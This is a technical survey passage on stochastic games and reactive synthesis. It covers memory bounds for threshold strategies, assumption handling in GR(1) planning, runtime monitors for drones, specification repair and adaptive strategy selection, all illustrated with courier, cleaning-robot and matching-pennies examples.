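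A contestant who ranks the bike first in a lexicographic order has no best strategy, because being willing to roll one more time always improves the chance of winning it. For targets that end the play, Berthon and colleagues showed that checking whether a lexicographic optimum exists is in both NP and coNP, as is checking whether the agent can exceed a given threshold for every target. If meeting the thresholds exactly is also allowed, their algorithm takes exponential time, because it must determine which boundary points are attainable. Finite memory is enough in all these cases.

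### Attaining the value in a game

Stochastic games add an opponent to these problems. When a parity constraint must hold surely and a parity task must succeed almost surely, earlier algorithms tried every memoryless strategy of the opponent but did not produce a strategy for the agent. Doyen and Guha give a recursive algorithm that produces one. The agent's strategy alternates between simple strategies, as the robot with two chargers does, and repeats them for longer and longer periods.

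Their algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but the problem is solvable in polynomial time if both conditions use a fixed number of priorities (the numbers attached to states). How much memory the agent needs depends on the types of the two conditions. A memoryless strategy is enough if the hard constraint is co-Büchi, and finite memory is enough if the task is Büchi. A Büchi constraint combined with a co-Büchi task can require infinite memory, as in the charger example.

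Yamauchi and Tei consider tasks that need not succeed with probability one. The constraint and the task are both Streett conditions. The agent uses deterministic strategies with finite memory, while the opponent may take the whole history into account. They classify three questions:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can the agent guarantee at least a given probability $q$, or more than $q$? | coNP-complete |
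| Can the agent attain the value, if nobody has supplied it? | P<sup>NP</sup>-complete |
| What is the exact value, as a fraction? | FP<sup>NP</sup>-complete |

P<sup>NP</sup> contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve by querying a solver for NP problems, where each query may depend on earlier answers. FP<sup>NP</sup> is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is an output such as a number. If the constraint and the task are parity conditions and at least one has a fixed number of priorities, the questions about $q$ and about attainment are each in both NP and coNP.

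Fixing the opponent's behaviour can make additional agent strategies sure. This complicates proving that the agent cannot guarantee $q$ by presenting a single memoryless opponent strategy that no sure strategy can beat. Suppose a guard controls the jammed door. Each time the courier tries it, the guard either tosses a fair coin to decide whether it opens, or just opens it. The value is 1 whether the guard always tosses the coin or always opens the door, but a sure strategy attains 1 only in the second case, where one try is enough.

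Yamauchi and Tei prove that some memoryless opponent strategy preserves both the value and whether the agent can attain it, from every starting state where the agent has a sure strategy. They construct this strategy by repeatedly splitting the opponent's actions at a state into two groups and keeping the group against which the agent does worse. The opponent loses nothing by dropping the other group, because an agent that fails the relevant test in the full game must also fail it against at least one group. If the agent could pass against each group separately, it could pass in the full game by continuing the strategy for the group containing the opponent's latest action and pausing the other strategy.

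The test for attainment keeps only the player actions that preserve the value, along with all chance outcomes. The agent passes if it can surely satisfy the constraint and, with probability one, end up in a recurring set of states whose final result is at least as good as the value of every state in the set. At the door, only "try" preserves the value, so the courier has no strategy left that surely satisfies the constraint, and it fails the test.

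Attainment is hard to decide because it can depend on which of two unknown values is larger. In one construction, the opponent chooses between two branches. The agent can attain 6/128 on the first, but on the second it can only approach a reference value by retrying, with each try succeeding half the time. If the reference value is 5/128, the value of the game is 5/128 and the agent cannot attain it. If the reference value is 7/128, the value of the game is 6/128 and the agent can attain it, because three tries on the second branch yield $\tfrac78 \times \tfrac{7}{128} = \tfrac{6.125}{128}$. Yamauchi and Tei build games in which these values encode the answers to a series of NP questions, each of which may depend on the answers before it.

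### How many tries a target needs

Suppose each try opens the door with probability 1/10, and the courier has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.99. After $j$ tries, the door is still closed with probability $0.9^j$, so the courier needs

$$0.9^{\,j} \le 0.01, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad j \ge \frac{\ln 100}{-\ln 0.9} \approx 43.7.$$

It must be prepared to try 44 times, which gives a success probability of 0.9903. With 43 tries, the probability is only 0.9892.

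A deterministic strategy for this needs 45 memory states, one for each try and one for stopping. It cannot use the same memory state for two tries. If it did, then on the all-failure play it would repeat everything it had done between them, return to that memory state again, and go on trying forever. In general, if each try succeeds with probability $1/q$ and the target is $1-1/r$, the minimum is

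$$1+\left\lceil \frac{\ln r}{-\ln(1-1/q)}\right\rceil$$

memory states. Raising the target from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of tries from 44 to 66. Reducing the chance of success per try from 1/10 to 1/100 increases it to 459.

In the proof by Yamauchi and Tei, the target is the value of a game in which the opponent first chooses between sending the courier to the door and giving it a fixed reward of 0.99. This game's value is 0.99, and the courier attains it if it is prepared to try up to 44 times.

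They also prove an upper bound for all games in which the agent can attain the value. The number of memory states it needs is at most

$$2^{O(n\log(n+1))}\; Q\,(1+\log R),$$

where $n$ is the number of states from which the agent can surely satisfy the constraint. For each chance distribution at these states, take the least common denominator of its probabilities; $Q$ is the product of these denominators. $R$ is a common denominator of the possible rewards. A single strategy of this size is sure from all $n$ states and attains the value wherever that is possible.

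The strategy counts the moves that improve the agent's prospects and switches permanently to a fallback after a fixed number of them. The limit must be high enough for the gains from these moves to outweigh the risk of ending in the fallback. A direct calculation gives a limit proportional to $R$. Yamauchi and Tei reduce this to $1+\log R$ by showing that, once the agent has completed a block of such moves, it completes another block of the same length with probability at most 1/2.

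The door example shows that the dependence on $Q$ and $R$ is the best possible for games of a fixed size with at least six states. The dependence on $n$ may be far from optimal. For the six-state game with the fixed reward of 0.99, the full formula gives an upper bound of about $6\times10^{17}$ memory states, although 45 are enough. The proof gives no efficient general method for finding the strategy.

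### What deterministic finite-memory strategies leave out

The classification by Yamauchi and Tei does not cover agents with infinite memory. Such memory can raise the value from 0 to 1, as in the example with two chargers. It need not be impractical, since the patient robot has to remember only the current round number and the failures in that round, and 40 bits are enough to number the first trillion rounds.

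In 2017, Berthon and colleagues solved the version with unrestricted memory for MDPs. They showed that deciding whether an agent can surely satisfy one parity condition while satisfying another with at least a given probability is in both NP and coNP. The same question remains open for stochastic games. The classification also doesn't cover agents that randomise with finite memory while surely satisfying a constraint.

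## Robot missions that check their assumptions while running

The guarantees so far hold against an opponent that may do anything the model allows. For a robot among people or other vehicles, such an opponent is often too strong. Suppose the agent is a drone taking turns with another drone on an open grid, and the other drone may move two cells for every cell the agent moves. In each round, the agent can increase the distance between them by at most one cell, but the other drone can reduce it by two. The other drone can therefore force a collision from every position, so the safe region is empty.

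A safe region can also be large but useless for the task. Planners therefore assume that the environment stays within certain limits, as Fremont and Seshia did for their surveillance drone. They note that a robot may have to replan when its assumptions no longer hold. To do so, it must detect the change while it can still stay safe.

### Putting an assumption into the hard constraint

Let $A$ be the set of plays on which the assumption holds and $C$ the set of plays that satisfy the original constraint. The planner replaces $C$ with

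$$C_A \;=\; \{\text{plays that lie in } C \text{ or outside } A\},$$

which expresses "if the assumption holds, then no violation occurs". If the assumption fails at a definite moment, the agent counts as having won from then on, as in the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, and pruning works as before.

Many robot planners use a format called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. It separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the robot, and planning takes polynomial time in the number of states. GR(1) also allows assumptions about recurring events, such as a door that keeps opening, but a monitor can never observe one of these failing.

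In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) criticise the formula because it requires nothing once the assumption has failed. In their example, a flight control system has to meet its deadlines as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the system could stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the formula. Ignoring one plane or responding a little late would be far better. A planner may well produce a system that stops, for instance because doing nothing needs a smaller circuit.

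The agent can also satisfy the formula by making the assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player. Similarly, if a drone's planner assumes that the other drone always stays at least two cells away, the drone could corner the other one, leaving it no move that keeps the distance, and then collide with it without violating the formula.

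GR(1) planners usually apply a stricter rule, under which the agent must keep its safety guarantees until the environment breaks a safety assumption. The agent therefore can't collide first and force the assumption to fail later, but it can still corner the other drone, because the assumption then fails before the collision.

Software can test whether a robot could force an assumption to fail before the robot moves. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include such a test in a planning tool that they have used to fly a quadcopter. The test removes the robot's own safety rules and gives it an impossible goal. If the robot can still win from a position that the environment's rules allow it to reach, it must be winning by making an assumption fail. The tool can then narrow the problem to a minimal set of assumptions. It issues a warning but doesn't block the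 controller.

The assumption that the other drone keeps its distance fails this test, but the assumption that it moves at most one cell per turn passes, because the agent cannot force it to move faster.

### The courier game under two assumptions

Suppose the courier's operator assumes that the gate is never blocked and that the ledge is never entered. The gate assumption removes one of the opponent's actions. The ledge assumption removes a chance outcome, so "short" always leads to the gate. Pruning and then working backwards gives these values:

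| Assumptions | Routes left at the start | Guaranteed probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| none | long | 0.60 |
| gate never blocked | long | 0.60 |
| ledge never entered | short, long | 0.60 |
| both | short, long | 1 |

With both assumptions, the short route is certain to reach the goal, but neither assumption helps on its own. If only the gate is reliable, the ledge still rules out the short route. If only the ledge is out of the way, the opponent blocks the gate and the courier has to retreat.

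Suppose the opponent blocks the gate after all. When the courier arrives at the barrier, an assumption monitor fires, and the courier switches to its fallback of retreating and gets home safely. Without the monitor, it might squeeze through, because any crash that follows a broken assumption still satisfies the formula.

If the courier lands on the ledge instead, the monitor raises the alarm just as promptly, but the only action left leads to a crash. If the true probability of reaching the ledge is still 0.1, the courier crashes on one trip in ten under the plan that supposedly guarantees delivery, even though the monitor raises the alarm each time.

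### When an alarm comes in time

After an alarm, the agent can no longer count on the assumption, so it faces the unrestricted opponent again. It can surely avoid a violation from then on exactly when its current state lies in $W$, the safe region computed without the assumption. Every step that breaks the assumption must therefore end inside $W$. More precisely, for every state $s$ that the plan may reach while the assumption holds, and every action $a$ that the plan or the opponent may take there,

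$$s' \in \mathrm{Succ}(s,a) \ \text{ and the step } (s,a,s') \text{ breaks the assumption} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s' \in W.$$

Blocking the gate leads to the barrier, which is in $W$. Slipping onto the ledge leads out of $W$.

Under this rule, monitoring an assumption can't make a deleted action safe. If a plan is safe while its assumption holds and also satisfies the rule, the plan and its fallback together form a strategy that is safe against every opponent. Pruning never deletes an action that such a strategy uses, so every action in the plan survives pruning done without the assumption.

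The assumption can still help the agent choose among the remaining actions. In the version of the game where the ledge leads home, pruning keeps "short", but that route has no guaranteed chance of delivery. If the gate is never blocked, as the courier assumes, the short route delivers with probability 0.9, compared with a guaranteed 0.60 on the long route. If the gate is blocked, the courier fails to deliver but stays safe. When the gate is blocked on a fraction $b$ of trips, the short route delivers with probability $0.9(1-b)$, which is higher than 0.60 when $b$ is below one third.

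A planner can get this result by pruning the game without any assumptions and then using the assumptions only to maximise the probability of completing the task. This isn't possible if the safe region is empty, as with the faster drone. Safety then depends on the assumptions, and a monitor may only be able to report that they have failed.

The rule supposes that the monitor detects a broken assumption immediately. If detection takes several steps, the agent follows its old plan in the meantime, and the play has to stay inside $W$ during those steps too. A designer can give the agent more time by monitoring early signs that an assumption may fail. For example, if a sensor detected ice on the ledge before the courier set out, the courier could take the long route.

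*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors of this kind on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned in advance of potentially dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The fallback may also be a person, who needs time to react. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller that checks whether the environment is following a strategy that could defeat it. The controller calls the operator at least a given number of steps before any state where a failure could occur, and doesn't call when the environment isn't behaving like an adversary.

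### Drones that monitor their own missions

A search drone can complete every step of its plan and still miss the person it is looking for. Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues call this a silent mission failure in *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*. The plan divides the search area into cells, and the planning model explicitly assumes that the drone takes each requested photograph before leaving the cell. The plan also relies on each photograph covering its whole cell, which is true only if the drone flies nearly level. This second assumption is implicit because the model has no variables for the drone's tilt. If a photograph misses part of its cell, the rescuers may wrongly conclude that nobody is there.

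Zudaire and colleagues monitor both kinds of assumption with stream runtime verification. A monitor reads streams of data, such as position and altitude, and computes new streams from them at every step. Its output can be a number as well as true or false, so it can report how far the drone has strayed, not just whether it has. The monitoring language, HLola, also lets engineers calculate in advance how much memory a monitor needs, however long the flight lasts.

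They tried three ways of using the results.

**Logging violations for later.** A small quadcopter flew real search missions over 116 cells, each 4 metres square. One monitor measured how far the drone entered a no-fly zone. The other checked that the drone stayed within a metre of its target, more than 8 metres up and tilted by less than about 3 degrees while taking each photograph. The monitors found violations in the recorded flights and used at most 13.4 MB of memory on the drone's small on-board computer.

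A simulated fixed-wing drone patrolled three locations as the wind increased. Its monitor repeatedly simulated the rest of the route to predict where the drone would end up. On the second flight from A to B, the predicted error rose above 100 metres, and the drone computed new routes until it found one that would reach B. The monitor also adjusted the airspeed to offset headwinds and tailwinds, and sent the drone home when the wind became too strong.

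In another simulated patrol, the monitor turned its predictions into events that the plan could respond to. Under the plan, the drone would retry a location after a near miss, skip it after a predicted failure, and land if it drifted too far off course. In a strong headwind, the drone skipped location A, flew to B, and later abandoned the mission.

The no-fly-zone monitor breaks the timing rule because it fires only once the drone is inside the zone. It helps people judge the flight afterwards but doesn't prevent the violation. The predictive monitors act in advance, but they predict whether the drone will reach its target, so they help it complete its task rather than stay out of the zone.

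The monitors barely interfered with navigation, and their memory use stayed practically constant. The evaluation shows individual flights and doesn't count missed violations or false alarms, so it provides little evidence of how reliable the monitors are.

A monitor can also contain mistakes. As printed, the simplified tilt check of Zudaire and colleagues only tests whether the roll angle is below 3 degrees, so a steep roll in the negative direction would pass. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues) gives a version for the same mission that uses the absolute value of the angle and catches steep rolls in both directions.

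Engineers proved that the C code generated for the NASA monitors matched the monitors' specification. Such a proof can't reveal an error in the specification itself, like a missing absolute value. The engineers also ran randomised tests to check that the monitors used limited time and memory and didn't crash.

### Repairing the plan after an alarm

A fallback keeps the robot safe but gives up the task. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, try to recover the task too. At each step, their monitor compares what the robot sensed before, the skill it was using and what it senses now. If this combination breaks an assumption, the program does the following:

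1. It adds the observed step to the assumption as an exception.
2. It looks for a new strategy that starts from the current situation.
3. If none exists, it searches for new skills that would make one possible, by changing where existing skills start or end.
4. If it finds no suitable skills, it stops and reports to the user.

The test used a mobile robot that carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The plan assumed that the cup would become full or empty only while it was on a table. During one trip to the assembly area, the cup became empty while the robot was carrying it. The constraint forbade the robot to bring an empty cup there, and the monitor stopped it one region short. After 10.7 seconds, the search returned two new movements that would take the robot back to the loading area.

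In another test, a stone appeared on the table where the robot was about to put a block. The program needed 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption, 16 seconds to find a different place for the block and 1.1 seconds to compute a new strategy.

These delays did no harm because the robot could safely stand still. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so it would need a fallback, such as circling, that stays inside the safe region during the search. The new plan also depends on assumptions. The program changes them only to allow the step it has just observed, so the stone could break another assumption by moving somewhere else.

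The search for new skills becomes too slow when there are many states. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, speed it up by prompting a language model to suggest skills. A formal check then determines whether a suitable strategy exists with these skills. If it doesn't, the program describes the problem to the language model in plain English and requests new suggestions. A poor suggestion therefore slows the search but can't produce an incorrect plan, provided the model of the environment is right. They tested the method on 12 violations in workspaces of different sizes.

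Other programs repair the specification instead of adding skills. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that monitors its assumptions. When an assumption fails, the program pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened and computes a new shield. If no shield can meet all the original requirements under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the requirements too.

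One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original shield relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks one of the rules, so the alarm comes after the play has left the safe region. The program responds by requiring the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

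After this repair, a learning agent with the adaptive shield complied with the repaired rules in every test. Those rules, however, allow the mine to flood while methane is present. Preventing an explosion is probably more important than preventing a flood, but the repair program set that priority without input from the mine's operator. It also had to pause the agent, and a real mine would keep flooding during the pause.

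The submarine game Seaquest gave better evidence for the method, because the ban on running out of oxygen stayed the same. The original shield was designed for oxygen that falls by one unit per step, but in the tests oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a certain level. When left unchanged, that shield failed every time. The adaptive shield kept the oxygen constraint in every test and gave up only the diver rescues that it could no longer guarantee. Its average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct rate from the start. Two learning methods without shields also kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they scored only about 20.

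A repair can also bring back the problem of forced failures. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes a controller that gives two devices access to a shared data bus. It must eventually grant every request, but it must never serve both devices at once or grant access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When that assumption failed, an earlier repair method restored the plan by dropping both the assumption and the safety rule against using a locked bus.

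The 2026 work looks for repairs that preserve more of the requirements. One candidate assumes only that the bus is unlocked whenever a device has access. According to Georgescu and colleagues, this preserves all the original guarantees. But if the bus stays locked forever while a request is waiting, the new assumption still holds as long as the controller grants nothing. The controller can't answer the request without using the locked bus, so it can satisfy the formula only by granting access anyway, which makes the assumption false. Another candidate, that the bus always becomes unlocked again, avoids this problem because the controller can wait.

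### Monitors that report a confidence

A robot can't always tell whether an assumption holds. An underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline may assume that its sonar measures distances to within a certain error, but it can't check this directly because it doesn't know the true distance. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption holds. If the vehicle is provably safe whenever all its assumptions hold, the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that it is safe.

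The bound is more useful if it leaves out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. The accuracy of the vehicle's distance estimate matters only when it detects an obstacle, as does the possibility of a false alarm. When it detects nothing, it may still have missed an obstacle, so that assumption stays in the bound. (The printed formula swaps missed obstacles and false alarms, contradicting the explanation beside it.) If six assumptions each hold independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all six hold is 0.74, but the chance that the four relevant ones hold is 0.81.

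Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, work out the method in detail:

1. Prove that the system is safe under an explicit combination of assumptions.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data, so that the assumption holds about 80% of the time when the monitor reports 0.8.
3. Combine the reports, for example by multiplying them.

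For safety, overconfidence is worse than excessive caution. Overconfidence here is the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeds the actual frequency. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most $e$, it overstates the probability of safety by at most $e$ too, because the system is always safe when the assumptions hold.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, with two monitors for each. The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

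| Monitor | Car: ranking score | Car: overconfidence | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state or model monitor alone, better score | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| state or model monitor alone, worse score | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| product squared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |

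Multiplying the two monitors' reports predicted safety better than either monitor alone and greatly reduced overconfidence. Averaging them works less well because a high report for one assumption can offset a low report for the other, and safety requires both assumptions to hold. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made the reported confidence much lower than the evidence justified.

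An agent with a threshold constraint can use such a report. If it may crash with probability at most $\nu$, and the monitor's overconfidence is at most $e$, it can go ahead when the reported confidence in safety is at least $1-\nu+e$. A courier with a crash limit of 0.28 and a monitor with an overconfidence of 0.18 needs a reported confidence of at least 0.90. With a crash limit of 0.14, it would need at least 1.04. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the courier could never take the short route on the basis of this monitor's report.

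Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how a robot should respond when its confidence drops. A robot that switches to a fallback too readily would abandon missions that are going well, since a broken assumption doesn't always lead to an accident. Under a hard constraint, no confidence below 1 justifies taking an action that pruning has deleted. The agent can still use the reported confidence to choose among the safe actions. In the version of the game where the ledge leads home, for example, it can take the short route only when the gate is probably open.

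## A cleaning robot that learns which doors will open

Suppose a cleaning robot has to keep visiting every room in a flat, which it can do only if every door keeps opening. No finite record of the doors' behaviour can confirm or refute the assumption that every door will keep opening, because a door that has been shut all morning may open in the afternoon, and a door that has opened a thousand times may now be locked for good.

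Ordinary monitors don't help here because they respond to events that happen at a definite moment, and "the door keeps opening" has no such moment. For example, *Incorporating Monitors in Reactive Synthesis without Paying the Price* (Azzopardi, Piterman and Schneider, 2021) uses a monitor that counts knocks on a door and, at a chosen number, hands control to a program that opens it. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) replaces the monitor's yes-or-no verdict with a score and lets the agent choose its strategy according to the scores.

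### The GR(1) formula

The robot's task is a GR(1) specification:

$$(\Box\Diamond A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \Box\Diamond A_m) \;\Rightarrow\; (\Box\Diamond G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \Box\Diamond G_n).$$

$\Box\Diamond S$ means that the play visits the set of states $S$ infinitely often. $A_i$ contains the states where door $i$ is open, and $G_j$ contains the states where the robot is in room $j$. (Full GR(1) specifications also include starting conditions and rules for single steps, which the game itself can represent.)

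The robot can satisfy this formula by going to each door in turn and waiting until it opens. If every door keeps opening, the robot keeps visiting every room. But if one door is locked for good, the robot waits in front of it forever. The formula is still true because one of its assumptions has failed, even though the robot could have kept cleaning the other rooms.

The robot could also satisfy the formula by blocking a door. Krishna and colleagues therefore allow only graceful strategies. A strategy is graceful if, after every history it can produce, the opponent can still make all the assumptions hold.

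Earlier methods could find either graceful strategies or strategies that meet as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. The best known bound for combining the two in one fixed strategy is doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. Such a strategy would also have to plan for doors that open only while the robot is elsewhere.

### Doors that do not react to the robot

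Krishna and colleagues call an opponent non-adversarial if it meets two conditions:

- The set of assumptions that hold is the same for every graceful strategy the agent might use.
- For each fixed strategy of the agent, there is a limit on the number of steps between two occurrences of each recurring event.

The agent doesn't know the set or the limits. A door that opens only while the robot is away violates the first condition, because it would stay shut if the robot waited beside it.

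The only randomness in these games comes from the agent. A door that opened with probability 1/2 at each step would break the second condition, because there is no fixed limit on how long it can stay shut. The monitors would still work with probability one. Krishna and colleagues prove that the scores converge as long as the gaps between openings grow more slowly than any exponential function of the number of openings, and with random openings the gaps grow only about logarithmically. But their theorem about the complete strategy requires fixed limits, so it does not cover stochastic games.

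### One strategy for each set of doors

If the robot knew which doors would keep opening, it could use the best strategy for exactly those doors. Before the robot starts work, the planner computes a library with one strategy for every subset of the assumptions:

1. Find the region $R$ of states from which the agent has a graceful strategy that satisfies the original formula against every opponent. Delete the agent's moves that lead out of $R$.
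2. Go through the sets of guarantees from largest to smallest and, for each one, through the sets of assumptions from smallest to largest.
3. For each pair, solve the game in which the agent must gracefully meet these guarantees whenever these assumptions hold.
4. Wherever the agent can win, store its strategy for this set of assumptions and for every larger set that has no strategy yet.

The planner considers larger sets of guarantees first, so it never needs to replace a stored strategy with a better one. With $m$ assumptions and $n$ guarantees, it solves up to $2^{m+n}$ games. That is 16 games for two doors and two rooms, but more than a million for ten of each. The bound on the total running time is exponential instead of doubly exponential.

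In return, the agent gets a weaker guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's first move takes it into one of two halves of the game, and it can never go back. If only one particular assumption holds, the agent can meet one guarantee in the first half and none in the second. It may enter the wrong half before it has learned anything, so Krishna and colleagues promise the best result only within the part of the game where play settles.

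### A score instead of a verdict

Each assumption has its own monitor, with a score $x$ and a decay rate $\alpha$. The score starts at 1. In the experiments, $\alpha$ starts at 0.5. At each step, the monitor resets $x$ to 1 and multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.9 if the door is open, or multiplies $x$ by $1-\alpha$ if it is shut.

If the door opens only finitely often, $\alpha$ eventually stops changing and the score decays to 0. If it keeps opening with bounded gaps, $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, so each gap lowers the score less than before and the score converges to 1. The agent does not need to be given the bound on the gaps.

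| Steps on which the door has been open | Decay rate $\alpha$ | Score after 20 steps shut | Steps shut until the score halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.0026 | 0.95 | 269 |
| 100 | 0.000013 | 0.9997 | about 52,000 |

As the last row suggests, the monitor is in practice very slow to detect a door that locks after standing open for a while, because the decay rate never rises again. If each step lasts a second and the door stands open for 100 seconds before it locks for good, the score takes more than 14 hours to fall to one half. This doesn't contradict the convergence proof, which concerns only the limit.

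### Matching pennies

Krishna and colleagues illustrate the method with a coin game. In each round, the agent shows heads or tails. The opponent sees this, then shows one side of its own coin or skips the round. The specification requires infinitely many matches on heads and infinitely many on tails, provided the opponent keeps showing both sides. All of the agent's strategies are graceful, because the agent cannot stop the opponent from showing either side.

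The agent can satisfy the specification against every opponent by showing heads until the coins match, then tails until they match, and so on. But if the opponent eventually stops showing heads and alternates between tails and sitting out, the agent ends up showing heads forever and never matches again. If it always showed tails, it would match every other round.

To choose a strategy, the adaptive agent gives each non-empty set of assumptions $B$ a weight. The weight is high if all the scores in $B$ are high and all the others are low:

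$$d_B = \min_{A\in B} x_A - \max\Big(\max_{A\notin B} x_A,\; \gamma_t\Big), \qquad \omega_B = \frac{1+d_B}{1-d_B}, \qquad \gamma_t=\frac{1}{\ln(3+t)}.$$

The term $\gamma_t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far, keeps the weights finite. For the empty set, another monitor checks whether any of the events still occurs. If its score is $x_\cup$, then $d_\emptyset = \min(1-2x_\cup,\,1-\gamma_t)$. At every move, the agent draws a strategy from the library with probability equal to the strategy's weight divided by the total weight.

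Suppose that after 100 steps the score is 0.02 for heads, 0.95 for tails and 0.96 for either side:

| Sides the opponent is assumed to keep showing | Stored strategy | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails | always show tails | 6.53 | 0.897 |
| heads and tails | show each side until it matches | 0.67 | 0.092 |
| neither | any | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| heads | always show heads | 0.04 | 0.005 |

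Krishna and colleagues prove that, against a non-adversarial opponent, the probability of drawing the strategy for the true set converges to 1, with probability one. The proof is difficult because the scores depend on the agent's moves, which depend on the scores. They solve this by finding a lower bound on the chance that, in any stretch of $2N$ steps, the agent draws the same strategy $N$ times in a row. The bound shrinks as play goes on, but so slowly that such runs keep occurring. If $N$ is at least the longest gap for that strategy, each run contains every recurring event at least once.

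A deterministic strategy could also guarantee infinitely many matches. The agent would show heads for one round, tails for two, heads for three, and so on. Eventually the tails phases would be longer than any gap between the opponent's tails. But the heads phases would grow too, so the agent would wait longer and longer between matches.

The random strategy converges slowly. Even with perfect scores of 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the formulas give "always show tails" a probability of only 0.93 after 100 steps and 0.97 after a million. That probability exceeds 0.99 only after about $7\times10^{20}$ steps.

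### Benchmarks

Krishna and colleagues built a prototype called Grace and compared it with a fixed-strategy method that extends work on robustness from 2010. The benchmarks are small control problems with 12 to 54 states, and do not include the cleaning robot. The table shows seven of the twelve:

| Benchmark | Assumptions and guarantees | Grace, seconds | Fixed strategy, seconds | Steps to convergence |
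|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching pennies | 2 of each | 6.6 | 1.4 | 193 |
| bus arbiter | 2 of each | 3.9 | 1.8 | 72 |
| lift | 2 of each | 6.3 | 2.4 | 97 |
| lift | 3 of each | 275 | 390 | 198 |
| buffer | 3 of each | 245 | 281 | 206 |
| dining philosophers | 3 of each | 635 | 992 | 218 |
| process scheduler | 3 of each | 2,787 | over 3,600 | 274 |

Grace was faster on eight of the twelve benchmarks, including all those with three assumptions and three guarantees. The times exclude translating the formulas into automata. The scheduler has only 40 states but took 46 minutes, so the library is still slow for anything but small problems.

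The last column gives the average number of steps until the probability of drawing the right strategy rose above 0.99 and stayed there. The formulas as printed cannot produce these numbers, because they keep every probability below 0.94 for the first 274 steps. The prototype presumably used a smaller $\gamma_t$ or none at all. The simulated opponents settled into a fixed pattern during the run, so we can infer little from the averages about events that stop after thousands of occurrences.

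### Repairing the specification instead

Grace keeps the specification and changes the strategy, whereas the adaptive shield that Georgescu and colleagues presented in 2025 weakens the specification when an assumption fails. If the guarantees have to change too, a GR(1) solver produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The repair program uses the counter-strategy to decide which guarantees to weaken, and repeats this until a strategy exists.

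This process starts only when a rule about single steps visibly fails, such as the rule that high water and methane never occur together in the mine. Georgescu and colleagues also tried the recurring goal that high water must always eventually clear. The solver showed that this was impossible if methane could stay forever, because the pump must not run in methane. They therefore added the assumption that, again and again, the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row.

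For this assumption, the monitor can only warn that no such break has occurred for a long time, and the warning does not trigger a repair. In the simulated mine, methane clears with probability 1/4 at each step, so about 0.3% of methane episodes last more than 20 steps. If the monitor warned after 20 steps, it would therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, since the assumption holds with probability one.

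The mine simulation is an MDP, but the shield comes from a game without chance. After 200,000 training steps, the controllers gave these average results over ten runs in a mine where high water and methane could coincide:

| Controller | Reward | Runs that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
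| learner with the original shield, switched off when every action breaks a rule | −747 | 0% |
| learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

With the adaptive shield, the learner earned only slightly less reward than with the original one, and it did much better than the fixed controller. But the last column covers only the two rules about when the pump must run or stay off, not whether high water always cleared. In general, this kind of shield keeps recurring goals achievable but doesn't make the agent pursue them.

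In Seaquest, the repair also removed recurring goals. When the faster loss of oxygen began at a depth of 35, the program dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. The solver could prove that no strategy would meet all these goals, so the program did not need to observe them failing.

### Computing the assumptions

Both methods start from assumptions that somebody has written down. Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, computes them from the game and the agent's goal, again for games without chance. The assumptions should have three properties:

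- **Sufficient:** if the opponent keeps to the assumption, the agent can reach its goal from every state where the two could do so by cooperating.
- **Implementable:** the opponent can keep to the assumption whatever the agent does.
- **Permissive:** every play that satisfies the agent's goal also satisfies the assumption.

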